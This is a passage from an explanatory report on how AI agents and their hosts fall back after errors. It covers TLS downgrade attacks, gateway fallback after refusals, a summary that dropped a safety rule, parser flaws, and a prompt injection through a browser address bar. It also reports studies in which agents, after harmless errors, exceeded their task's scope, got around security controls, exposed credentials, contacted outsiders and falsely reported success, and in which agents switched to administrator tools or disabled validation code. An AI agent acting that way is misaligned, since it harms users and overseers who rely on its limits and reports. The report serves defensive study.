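An agent may also switch tools after an error, sometimes to a more powerful one. If the risk rose from 2% on the first try to 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% on the next four, the total risk would be about 27%, nearly three times that of five tries at 2% each. A better estimate comes from running whole tasks with faults and retries included, and counting how many end in harm.

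### Browsers that retried with older encryption

Web browsers used to retry failed connections with weaker protection. Browsers and servers encrypt their traffic with TLS, a protocol that replaced SSL 3.0 in 1999. Normally the two sides agree on the newest version they both support, and they can detect tampering with that choice. But some servers broke off the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't recognize. Browser makers worked around this by having the browser retry with older versions, down to SSL 3.0 if necessary.

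The browser had no way to detect why a connection had failed. An attacker who controlled the network, such as the operator of a rogue wireless hotspot, could make the first attempts fail, and the browser would then offer SSL 3.0 even to a server that supported much better protocols. In October 2014 three Google researchers, Bodo Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz, published an attack called POODLE, which showed that a flaw in SSL 3.0 let such an attacker recover small secrets, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in. Mozilla estimated then that only about 0.3% of Firefox's secure connections used SSL 3.0. Like the 0.1% outage rate in the earlier example, that figure applied to normal conditions, not to an attack.

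Möller and Adam Langley, the engineer who had criticized soft-fail, wrote a fix that became the internet standard RFC 7507 in April 2015. A browser that retries with an older protocol version marks its opening message as a fallback. If the server supports a newer version than the one offered, the fallback should not have been necessary, so the server ends the connection with an error. A very old server ignores the marker and connects as before. An attacker can't remove the marker undetected, because the two sides confirm at the end of the opening exchange that they saw the same messages.

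This works only if both sides have installed the update, and it leaves connections to very old servers as weak as ever. The lasting solution was to remove the weak option. Chrome and Firefox turned off SSL 3.0 within a few months, and a June 2015 standard prohibited it. The major browsers dropped the first two versions of TLS in 2020, and a 2021 standard formally retired both those versions and the RFC 7507 marker.

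Both remedies would suit agents. The host could label the lighter scan in the upload example as "first page only, full scanner timed out", and the upload tool could then reject that scan if the full scanner is working again. Or the developer could not give the agent a first-page scan at all.

### Falling back to another model

Many companies connect to AI models through a gateway, a program that passes requests to models from several providers. If one model is down, the gateway can send the request to another, which may refuse different requests. The developer may also have tested the agent's instructions only on the first model.

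Some gateways can also switch to another model after a provider blocks a request on policy grounds. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has a separate setting for this. Switching can be useful when a filter blocks a harmless question. But if the gateway tries each model in turn, the request fails only if every model declines. Suppose three models each answer a harmful request 5% of the time, independently. The retry formula gives a 14% chance that at least one will answer. Models with similar training probably decline many of the same requests, which would lower the figure, while one lax model in the chain would raise it.

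Anthropic deliberately moves some requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that automated classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and 5.1 for certain subjects, including offensive cybersecurity and much of biology. If a classifier blocks a request, one of the company's Opus models usually answers instead. Anthropic says it does this for biology because Opus 5 is less capable in the field and so can't help a malicious user as much, but admits that the switch also affects legitimate researchers.

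Here the fallback is meant to be safer than the original, so it isn't a downgrade in the sense used for POODLE. Opus has its own safeguards and can block the request again. According to its *Fallback credit*, Anthropic also limits each model to a list of fallback targets, which for Fable 5.1 are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A developer's own gateway doesn't have to follow that list.

Switching to a less capable model mid-task can still cause problems. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the user never opened can trigger a switch. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back. In Li's experiment, the weaker models were much more likely to repeat an action after a lost reply, though Opus 4.8 was not among the models tested. A developer who has tested an agent only on Fable can't assume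 it will handle a payment timeout equally well after the switch.

Developers can easily miss the switch to a fallback model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that if a classifier blocks a streamed reply before any text appears, the stream begins with the fallback model's answer. No event marks the change, so developers have to check the usage record. In a group of agents, only the one that received the refusal switches models. Retry buttons and tool-use continuations often build their own requests and can omit the fallback setting. Retrying the same request doesn't help, because the blocked content is still in the conversation and triggers the block again.

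When developers send their own requests, the fallback runs only if they ask for it. They can list up to three fallback models, and the response identifies the one that answered, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Evaluators need the same information because a score may otherwise mix the behavior of two models. Testing software from UK AISI, a British government institute, records which model produced each output, according to its documentation page *Fallbacks*.

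When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation said that a safeguard would make the model less effective on requests about developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported complaints from AI researchers that this would slow their work. Within days Anthropic made the safeguard visible, so that flagged requests openly fell back to Opus 4.8. This at least lets a user who gets a poor answer find out why. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the company's apology for having "made the wrong tradeoff". He welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

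### Instructions lost in a summary

The summary that a host substitutes for a long conversation can also be weaker than the original, if it leaves out a safety rule.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how this happened with the agent OpenClaw. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an email inbox, but to do nothing until told. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, so the host had to summarize the conversation, and by Yue's account the instruction to wait got lost. The agent began deleting email. Yue's messages from a phone didn't stop it, so Yue had to run to the computer it was on.

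This is one user's account of a single incident, but the explanation fits how summarization works. It also shows why the trial gave false confidence, since the test inbox was too small to trigger a summary that could drop the rule.

Nothing had timed out or crashed, so the agent had no error to react to, and it continued the task without the rule. A host can repeat important instructions after every summary, which helps as long as the model follows them. A stronger protection is a permission rule in the host that holds every deletion until the user approves it. That rule is not part of the conversation, so a summary cannot remove it.

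### Amazon's advice against fallback, and for it

The essay that described the shipping-speed outage is also Amazon's best-known argument against fallback. AWS published it in December 2019, and it is based on a 2006 internal document called *Modes Considered Harmful*. The essay says that Amazon almost never uses fallback and recommends improving the main method instead.

AWS suggests several ways to avoid needing a fallback. A service can return the error and let the calling program handle it. It can also receive data before it needs it, as AWS's virtual servers do with login credentials. These stay valid for many hours, so a short interruption does no damage. If a second method is essential, AWS recommends using it all the time, for instance by choosing randomly between the two methods' answers. AWS also warns about retries, because a service may need hardly any for months and then suddenly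 need thousands. For this reason, AWS recommends monitoring the retry rate and setting an alarm.

AWS's current guidance for agents, *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, by contrast lists "having no fallback path" among common mistakes. It recommends a fallback chain for each critical tool, from the primary tool to a secondary one, then to a degraded mode, and finally to a person. It also recommends an automatic cutoff that stops calls to a failing tool after, for example, five timeouts in a row and tests the tool again after 30 seconds.

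AWS evidently doesn't regard the two positions as incompatible. *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, part of its general reliability advice, still lists the older essay as further reading. The situations also differ, because Amazon's engineers could make their own database or cache more reliable, but a developer whose agent depends on another company's search service usually can't improve that service. An agent without a planned fallback may also improvise one, and a short list of approved substitutes is easier to review than whatever the model might produce.

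The older objections still apply to those substitutes. The newer guidance has developers track each tool's success rate, speed and errors, but they couldn't tell from these figures that the secondary scanner looks for fewer kinds of data than the primary. The guidance also has no step for running the chain regularly, which the older essay treats as essential. In the upload example, a sensible chain would go from the primary scanner to another with the same coverage, and then to a person. The host could send some of each day's reports to the second scanner even when the primary is working, so that if the second stops detecting things, the developers find out before they need it.

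## Lenient parsing and secondary input channels

Lenient parsing is also a form of fallback. If a model writes a tool call with a missing bracket, a lenient host infers the intended call and continues. This avoids a retry when the inference is correct, but otherwise the host can run an action that nobody approved.

### The robustness principle

The 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol recommended that software be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts, because people might interpret the specification differently. This advice to tolerate imperfect input became known as the robustness principle, and many engineers credit it with helping the internet succeed.

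*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) criticizes one interpretation of the robustness principle. The document (RFC 9413) comes from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on internet standards. Thomson and Schinazi agree that software should survive bugs and hostile input, but not that it should silently accept faulty input or act on what the sender probably meant. If a widely used program accepts a mistake, the programs that make the mistake keep working and nobody fixes them. New programs then have to accept it too, and the flaw becomes an unofficial part of the standard. Thomson and Schinazi would often prefer a fatal error, because someone then notices the problem early.

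The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, since some engineers doubted that the advice applies everywhere. The document allows flexibility where people write the input, as with web pages. Model output is similar because models make occasional mistakes that a developer can't simply patch. But a model can read an error message and correct its call within seconds, and strict parsing is supposed to provide that kind of feedback.

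### When the checker and the executor disagree

Lenient parsing is most dangerous when two programs read the same input. In a parser mismatch, the program that checks the input interprets it differently from the program that acts on it, so the second program runs something the first did not approve.

The classic case is HTTP request smuggling, which security researchers described in 2005. Many websites have a proxy that checks incoming requests and forwards them to the main server over a shared connection. Both programs have to determine where each request ends, and HTTP has more than one way to mark this. If a request contains conflicting marks, the proxy and the server may each accept it but follow different ones. The server can then read two requests where the proxy checked only one. This can happen without either program crashing, and each may be following a reasonable rule. The 2022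 version of the standard lets servers reject requests with conflicting marks and requires them to close the connection after responding to such a request.

Parser mismatches can occur in agents without any attacker. A model's command passes through the host, a shell and the operating system before it reaches the program that runs it, and each step may reinterpret quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 47,828 commands that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex issued on six developers' Windows machines. They replayed the commands through stand-ins that recorded what each step received without executing anything.

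About a quarter of the commands had features, such as embedded code or backslashes, that put them at risk of being changed on the way. Of these, 10% were changed, or about 2.5% of all commands. For Claude Code's Bash tool, the rate among at-risk commands was 12%. The way the host started the shell caused the problem. On Linux, where Codex passes each command to the shell as a single argument, all 161,214 commands from an outside developer's sessions arrived intact.

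Many of the changes to agents' commands caused no error. The Bash tool sometimes merged pairs of backslashes, and 81% of the affected commands that ran did the wrong thing without an error message. When a changed command did fail, the error usually misled the agent. Of 426 parse errors in Bash or Python, 306 came from changes made after the agent wrote the command, but the messages referred to the agent's own text. An agent that believes such a message will rewrite a correct command. In one test, 13 models each wrote a valid command to save code changes with a note containing quotation marks, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended note.

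In these cases, a host that checks a command as the model wrote it would approve one command and run another, though Yang and colleagues did not test permission checks.

Tool servers can also alter a call. Yang and colleagues tested 22 servers, and 10 changed at least one input. One server that fetches web pages replaced backslashes in addresses with forward slashes and reported success.

### A parser that ran what it could not read

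vLLM is an open-source program that companies use to run language models on their own servers. Models write tool calls as text, and vLLM has parsers that convert this text into structured calls for the host. One of them, for the Qwen3-Coder model, had a dangerous fallback.

The parser normally converted each value to its declared type, such as a number or text. If it didn't recognize the type, it tried to read the value as JSON, a standard data format. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-9141*, if that also failed, the parser passed the value to `eval()`, which runs text as Python code.

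The fallback treated an unreadable value as harmless data, such as a list written in Python syntax instead of JSON. But a user can influence what a model writes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), a vulnerability record, warns that any logged-in user who got the model to put code in a tool call could run that code on the server. It rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. The flaw affected only servers with tool calling turned on and this parser selected, and only when a value's type was missing or unrecognized. Tests in which every tool declared its types properly would never have reached the faulty line.

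Permission rules in the host would not have helped, because the code ran on the model server while vLLM was still preparing the call, before the host could check it.

vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.10.1.1, in August 2025. A later pull request on GitHub describes vLLM's parser as trying JSON first and then a Python function that accepts only plain values, such as numbers, text and lists. The parser still tolerates Python-style lists, but its fallback can no longer run a program. This is a good pattern for fallbacks in general, since the substitute has no more power than the method it replaces.

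Even a parser that can't run code may change what a call means. A copy of a Qwen3-Coder parser on Hugging Face expects certain settings to be "true" or "false". If the model writes anything else, the parser logs a warning and uses "false". If the upload tool from the earlier example had a "scan first" setting and the model wrote "yes", the parser would turn this into "false", and the tool would upload the report without a scan. The repaired call would be well formed, so a later format check would pass it.

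Parsers for the same model can also disagree. In a GitHub issue, a developer reported that SGLang, another program for running models, accepted a tool call that a library called Renderers marked as invalid JSON. The call contained "True", as written in Python, instead of the "true" that JSON requires. The developer asked which parser should be treated as authoritative. An agent that passes its tests with one parser may behave differently in production with another.

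Similar conversions can alter what the model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the software turned an empty message into a list containing an empty piece of text. Kimi K2's prompt template was written for plain text, so it copied the list's brackets and labels into the conversation. The software treated the two forms as equivalent, but the conversion added text to the model's prompt that nobody had written.

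### An address bar that took links for instructions

In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. Its address bar accepts both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT, which can act as an agent in the browser. If a user enters a valid address, Atlas opens the page. SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* points out that at launch, Atlas treated other text as a request to ChatGPT by default, whereas most browsers would run a web search.

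This fallback treated anything other than a valid address as a request the user had written, but people often paste links without reading them. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025), published three days after the launch, reported that Atlas would accept a malformed web address containing instructions as a trusted request from the user. The demonstration made the agent open the website of NeuralTrust, the security company where Jordà works. The report also suggests, but does not demonstrate, that an attacker could have files deleted from a user's online storage. The user would have to paste the malformed link, and OpenAI has other safeguards, such as pausing the agent on some sensitive sites until the user is watching.

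The address check correctly rejected the text, which was not a valid address. The mistake was to trust the text more because it had failed the check. A link normally only determines which page opens, but an instruction can direct the agent to act in the user's logged-in accounts. A web search is a safer fallback because pasted text can do much less as a search query.

Jordà recommends that the browser refuse an ambiguous address instead of turning it into a request, and that users choose explicitly between opening a page and asking the agent. OpenAI's release notes for the browser, *ChatGPT Atlas* (2026), mention no fix up to March 10, 2026. OpenAI added an option to make Google the default search engine in November 2025. In January 2026, it added an "Auto" mode that chooses between ChatGPT and Google for each query, so the software still guesses what the user wanted. These changes may affect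 where a malformed address ends up, but the notes don't connect them to Jordà's report.

### Inputs that skip the main check

A filter can work correctly and still miss input that arrives by another route. Developers usually build the first filter for chat messages, then add file uploads, images and more tools. Input from these added channels may not pass through the filter.

AISIX is a gateway that screens traffic between applications and AI models. According to AISIX's *Guardrail Behavior*, it applies no guardrails to its routes for uploading and downloading files, even if the developer has set those guardrails to fail closed. A personal data filter that would block a customer list in a chat message would therefore not check the same list in an uploaded file.

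The gap isn't visible in the logs either, because the fields that record guardrail activity are empty for file requests. AISIX warns that an empty field does not confirm that a guardrail checked the request, and it advises developers to screen files before they reach the gateway.

Other gaps depend on configuration. AISIX lets developers attach a guardrail to one model, but the guardrail doesn't run if a request reaches that model through a group that shares traffic among several models. A developer who adds a group to handle outages could therefore lose a filter. The gateway can also limit its input check to the latest turn of a conversation. This keeps one old match from blocking every later request, since an agent resends the whole history each time, but the model still receives the unchecked history.

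Images are harder to screen because a model can read words in a picture that a text filter can't detect. AISIX checks the "text-bearing parts" of most requests, but its real-time connections relay binary data without checking its content. If the report in the upload example were a set of photographed pages, a scanner that searches only for text would find nothing sensitive, and the host might record the report as clean. The host could extract the words from the images first, but the extraction software may misread a blurred line that the model reads correctly, which is another parser mismatch. For sensitive uploads, treating a page with no readable text as unscanned would be safer.

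Error messages are also an input, though developers may think of them as diagnostics. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) counted 3,001 error messages in 150 widely used tool servers, of which 949 include instructions on what to do next. The tools' developers wrote these instructions in good faith for other developers, but an agent may carry them out. Lian and colleagues cite Patel and Pai (2026), who showed that agents follow planted instructions more readily in error messages than in successful results. A host that screens only successful tool results therefore leaves the riskier error messages unscreened.

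### Rejecting or repairing

The drawbacks of strict rejection depend on what happens after the host rejects a call. *ToolGate* (2026), which tests formal conditions before and after each tool call, stopped 29.4% of calls on MCP-Universe, a demanding set of agent tasks. 5.1% of calls failed because of their format, 8.4% contained invented values, such as an identifier that didn't exist, and 4.1% came before a necessary earlier step. A more forgiving parser could help with format errors, but it can't supply a real identifier or perform the missing step.

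Even a format error rate of 5.1% per call would be high if each rejection ended the task. If errors are independent, a task with 20 calls would have a 65% chance of at least one. In practice, a host can return the error and let the model try again, so an error often just adds an extra call.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of correcting and checking tool calls as they leave the agent. Their system, developed at Airbnb, automatically searches for improvements to an agent's instructions and to the code around its tools. It could edit that code to correct malformed arguments silently, to block a call with an error so that the model could retry, or to block a call until the agent had completed a required step. The original agent passed 51% of cases on a standard test of tool calling. Editing the instructions alone raised the score by 5.8 percentage points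 on average, while editing both the instructions and the code raised it by 14.2.

The gains depended heavily on limiting these edits. When the system could rewrite the surrounding code freely, the gain fell to 6.5 points. In a simulated retail service, it fell from 14.9 to 4.7 points. Zhao and colleagues warn that unconstrained changes can alter the meaning of a call, and they recommend that people review and test such code before release. Their results support narrow, checkable corrections but don't separate the effect of repair from that of rejection, because the successful systems could use both. The study measured completed tasks, so a repair that bypassed a safeguard and still reached the right final state would have counted as a success.

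Yang and colleagues' tool combines the two approaches. It delivers a command in a form that the faulty step can't reinterpret, such as a file, and refuses the command if no such form exists. On their benchmark, this recovered 79.2% of the failures in which a command had changed in transit. One Windows setup couldn't carry multi-line commands, so the tool refused 54 calls there, and the number of changed calls fell from 41 to zero. The agent learns from such a refusal what did not run and why, so it can write the command differently.

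A host that repairs a call should check the repaired version and then run exactly that version. Suppose the model tries to upload a report but leaves out part of the destination. If the host checks authorization before completing the address, it may send the report somewhere nobody approved. The host should also tell the model what it changed, since the model may otherwise base its next steps on the original call.

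AISIX applies a similar rule to streamed chat replies. It rebuilds each piece of the reply from what its parser extracted, so it never delivers a piece that the parser couldn't read. This may remove some legitimate content. On two other routes, AISIX relays pieces in an unfamiliar but valid format without scanning them, because rejecting them would cut off correct replies.

Comparing the text before and after a repair can raise false alarms, because different text can mean the same thing. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a plain text comparison wrongly flagged 15 of 35 harmless differences. Their method compared the two versions using the receiving program's parser and agreed with human reviewers on all 115 sampled pairs. A host could use the same technique to confirm that the command it approved is the one the shell will run.

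The argument for rechecking repaired calls rests mainly on how these failures work, since none of these studies compared strict rejection with checked repair on the same calls. It seems reasonable to let a host fix a missing bracket in a web search call but to require a new call from the model when a recipient, an amount or a safety setting is unclear.

Designers can also decide in advance how much to discard when an input is faulty. Internet providers use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which routes they can offer. Its standard originally required a network to reset the whole connection after a malformed update, but many networks ignored this rule, and some dropped only the affected route. Thomson and Schinazi describe how a 2015 standard turned the practice into precise rules for different errors. An agent's host could similarly cancel the malformed call and anything that depends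 on it, then continue the rest of the task.

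## What agents do after an ordinary error

Nobody can review an improvised fallback in advance, so researchers have to cause an error and watch what the agent does next. Several groups did this in 2026 with everyday errors such as a missing file.

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) describe an early trial in which they asked an agent to open a text file on a researcher's website. The site returned a 404 (page not found) error. The agent looked for the file elsewhere, found the researcher's public code and read every text file in it. One was a well-known AI safety test that includes requests for bioweapon instructions. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, even though nobody had attacked the agent or asked it for anything harmful. The matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

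### Seven errors and 2,000 runs

Jha and colleagues use the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behavior that follows a harmless error, with no attacker involved. To measure it, they ran agents in a container, an isolated software environment, and made it return chosen errors for certain files and web pages. The tasks were short and innocent, such as summarizing a file in two sentences.

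| Error | What the user asked for | Runs with unsafe behavior of medium or high severity |
|---|---|---|
| File missing | A summary of the file | 80.6% |
| Software component missing | Running a script and reporting the result | 10.6% |
| No permission to read a file | A summary of the file | 80.0% |
| File open only to administrators | One value from the file | 89.4% |
| Web page not found (404) | An analysis of online data | 69.5% |
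| Web page only partly retrieved | Details from the page | 14.4% |
| Too many requests (429) | An analysis of online data | 91.7% |

The table covers 1,920 runs with eight models, six of them from OpenAI. The hosts were Codex, Magentic-One, Claw Code and the HAL Generalist Agent. GPT-5 ran in all four and accounts for nearly half of the runs, while the other models ran in one or two. A pilot added 80 runs of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, using four of the errors. Of all 2,000 runs, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity, with an average of two per affected run. The agents left about half of these behaviors out of their final reports.

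In 406 successful, error-free runs of the same tasks, Jha and colleagues found one such behavior of medium severity and none of high severity. The behavior is therefore unlikely to come from the tasks themselves or from a grader that flags ordinary work.

The study sorts unsafe behavior into 13 types in five categories. Scope overreach means searching far beyond the task, for example through unrelated files or a stranger's website. Boundary subversion means weakening or getting around a security control, or advising the user to do so. Unauthorized access and disclosure means trying to open protected files or exposing private content. Unauthorized outreach means contacting a third party without permission, or preparing to. In one run, an agent that could not download a data set found the website owner's address in a résumé and used a simulated email tool to request the file. The last category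 is misleading reporting. One agent received a search engine page instead of the data it wanted, analyzed the page's code as if it were the data, and reported success.

The same model behaved differently depending on the host. Among the GPT-5 runs, the HAL agent produced 58% of the unauthorized outreach, and Codex produced 85% of the false or unsupported claims. Test results from one host may not apply when a developer moves the model to another.

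### What the 64.9% includes

The language model GPT-5.4 mini did the grading. It rated a behavior's severity low if the risk was narrow or negligible, medium if the risk was broader, and high if there were substantial consequences for privacy, security, safety or people outside the task. In a check of 260 behaviors, its labels matched human experts' labels 96.5% of the time for behavior type and 89.2% of the time for severity. Jha and colleagues also gave 150 of the flagged runs to a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the first 82% of the time on whether a run contained a meltdown. If every such disagreement removed a run from the count, the overall rate would still be about 53%.

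High agreement shows that the graders applied the definitions consistently, but people can still dispute them. A broad search of public websites for a missing data set counts as medium, although some users would welcome it. So does giving the user a specific command that would unlock a protected file. An agent that stops and explains how to grant access is arguably behaving well, because the user then decides. Plans count too, even if the agent never carried them out. Other cases are much harder to defend. One agent lacked permission to read a file but exposed the secret inside it anyway, along with the researchers' own access key for OpenAI's service.

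Three of the seven errors also aren't faults in the sense used here. File permissions and request limits both restrict what the agent may do, so these errors are closer to denials. By the study's counts, agents behaved unsafely in 87% of runs with those three errors and 56% of runs with the other four. Agents therefore often behaved unsafely after true faults, but the headline figure also includes the errors closer to denials, which call for a different response.

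The rates for true faults ranged from 10.6% to 80.6%. The wording of the tasks may explain part of this range. In the task with the missing component, the user asked whether a script had run properly, so an agent could finish the job by reporting the error. When an agent couldn't find the file it was meant to summarize, it could either say so or start searching.

The agents also had very broad permissions. In three of the hosts they had full access to files and the command line, and in at least one permission scenario they could become administrator without a password. Jha and colleagues argue that many people run agents this way. Tighter permissions would prevent some of the harm, though many of the blocked attempts would still count in the study.

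Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they tested only a few errors, one at a time. That is reasonable for the range of possible behaviors, but the rate could be lower in everyday use, where most runs may have no errors and the errors that do occur may be milder.

### Longer runs and more capable models

Errors made runs two to three times as long as the same tasks without errors, and the runs with unsafe behavior were longer still. Longer runs give agents more chances to make a mistake, though agents may also become less careful as they explore. The runs with errors contained 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000. If every step carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one harmful step would be 29% in a five-step run and 50% in a ten-step run. Much of the link between run length and unsafe behavior could therefore arise even if agents didn't change their behavior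 during a run.

A simple response is to limit the number of steps in a run. Jha and colleagues calculated that a five-step limit would have prevented 50% of the meltdowns but also cut off 35% of the successful error-free runs. A 20-step limit would have cut off only 4% of the successful runs but prevented only 5% of the meltdowns.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) instead sets limits for each kind of task. The system uses records of similar tasks to estimate how many tool calls, how many calls that change something and how much text a task normally needs. If a call would exceed one of these limits, the system holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. The system also restricts which tools the agent may use.

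Du and colleagues tested the system on two of the *Agent Meltdowns* errors, which also partly replicated the original study. Without any defense, agents behaved unsafely in 83.3% of the runs with a missing web page, compared with 69.5% in the original. When agents hit a limit on requests, the rate was only 11.1%, compared with 91.7%. This second difference is too large to be due to chance, so something in the setup, such as the model, the host or the grading, must have a large effect.

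With RATION on, no run with either error was unsafe, and the agents still completed every task when there was no error. The best of the other defenses, which were designed to stop planted instructions, left 25% of the missing-page runs unsafe. But the percentages reported for missing pages are all multiples of one-twelfth, so there may have been as few as 12 runs per defense. A defense with a true failure rate of 22% would have no failures in 12 runs about one time in twenty.

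More capable models may show some of these behaviors more often. Five of the 13 behaviors became more common with each newer OpenAI model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and with each larger version of GPT-5.4. These were mostly searches and technical workarounds, which take some skill. The other eight did not rise steadily. The evidence is tentative because the trend comes from one company's models and, apart from GPT-5, each model had only 84 runs with errors in each host. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason did not reduce its meltdowns.

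### Picking a more powerful tool than the task needs

*Agent Meltdowns* does not show whether the agents could have finished safely. If a web page doesn't exist, for example, the only safe choice may be to stop. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPrivBench, a benchmark in which there is always a safe way to finish.

Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three have low privilege, meaning limited authority, and three have high privilege. To enroll a student in a course, for example, the agent can use one of three normal enrollment tools or an administrator's tool that skips the enrollment rules. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the job alone.

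The first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The high-privilege tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, so it can easily finish by retrying. In the terms used earlier, the six tools are paths to the same effect, and switching to a high-privilege one is usually a downgrade.

The benchmark's over-privilege rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one. Across eleven models, the rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. (The match with the *Agent Meltdowns* figure is a coincidence.) Six models exceeded 30%.

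GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool too early in 53 scenarios, or 9.7%. It had not yet tried a low-privilege tool in 5 of these, had tried one in 13, and had tried two in 35. If every run that had not yet switched had continued through both failures, the chance of switching would have been 0.9% at the start, 2.4% after one failed tool and 6.7% after two. Some runs must have ended earlier, so the last two figures are probably too low. A test in which no tools failed would have detected only the 5 cases where GPT-5.2 had not tried a low-privilege tool first.

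In one enrollment run, the first tool returned an error message with a request to retry because the service was briefly unreachable. The agent switched to the administrator's tool and enrolled the student without the usual checks. The student had met all the requirements, so the record was correct.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower its over-privilege rate. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. One model's score for harmful behavior on a standard test fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its over-privilege rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model also became much less willing to help with harmful requests, yet its over-privilege rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Enrolling a student is harmless, so learning to recognize harmful requests does not teach a model to avoid excess privileges when it carries out that task.

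### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

An agent might choose a high-privilege tool only because the tool descriptions don't make the difference in privilege clear. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2026. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models after labeling each tool with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10.

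Three of the models were also tested without any failures, which shows the effect of the errors directly. Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked and in 56.6% when tools failed. A larger Qwen model went from 6.1% to 63.4%. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, didn't escalate after failures, but it often called tools that did not exist.

Parkinson and colleagues noticed that the original measure misses many cases because it stops counting once the agent has tried each low-privilege tool once, even though each would work on a second call. The table gives their results for the five larger models. The first three columns of figures are for agents without labels or special instructions.

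| Model | Used a high-privilege tool before trying all the others | Used one at any point | Finished without one | Finished without one, given labels and an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 51.1% |

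Kimi K2.5 looks fairly safe by the original measure but very unsafe by the broader one. It usually tried all three low-privilege tools, got a temporary error from each, and then used a high-privilege tool instead of retrying any of them.

Labels alone lowered the original measure for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had little room to improve. For Qwen3.5-397B, it fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels in the same format that gave an irrelevant response time did not help, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. But for four of the models, the labels mostly delayed the switch. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of early switching fell by 12.9 percentage points, while its rate of later switching rose by 21.3 points.

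The last column combines the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level first. This worked much better, probably because the agent then had a rule for what to do after an error. Even so, five of the eight models never finished more than a third of the tasks without a high-privilege tool under any combination. A developer who wants to rule out a high-privilege tool still has to block it with a permission rule in the host or leave it out.

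Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a high-privilege tool, but it finished only 19.9% of tasks with any tool. It usually tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This is safe, but the user has to repeat a request that one more call would have completed. With the instruction alone, the model finished 30.0% of the tasks without a high-privilege tool, up from 11.9%, so persisting with low-privilege tools made it more useful without making it less safe.

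In these simulations, high-privilege tools never fail and using one has no bad consequences. Real tools are also seldom interchangeable. The exact rates also depend on the setup. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while the follow-up measured 12.9%, but the five larger models ranked in the same order in both studies.

### Failures that users reported

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI coding systems and confirmed 547 safety failures in everyday use. The agent broke an explicit instruction in 221 of them, destroyed something, such as working code, in 134, and got around an access control in 100. One incident could fall into several categories. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 as high or critical in severity.

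Some of these incidents resemble the experiments. An agent that hit an authorization error while debugging took credentials from the developer's computer and exposed them in an outside service's logs. Another responded to a type error by turning off the validation code that raised it. But many incidents did not start with an error. In one, an agent set up an oversized cloud database, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The study supports the claim that agents cause serious harm during ordinary work, but it doesn't show how much of that harm follows an error.

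Bug fixing and setup or configuration together accounted for more than 65% of the incidents, and Al Hasan and Biswas recommend tighter limits for these tasks. They also point out that their figures describe reported incidents, not failures per task. Working out which tasks are riskiest would require knowing how many of each kind agents had attempted. For example, if users reported 200 failures from a million bug-fixing sessions and 20 from 20,000 documentation sessions, bug fixing would have ten times as many reports but a lower rate per session, 0.02% compared with 0.1%.

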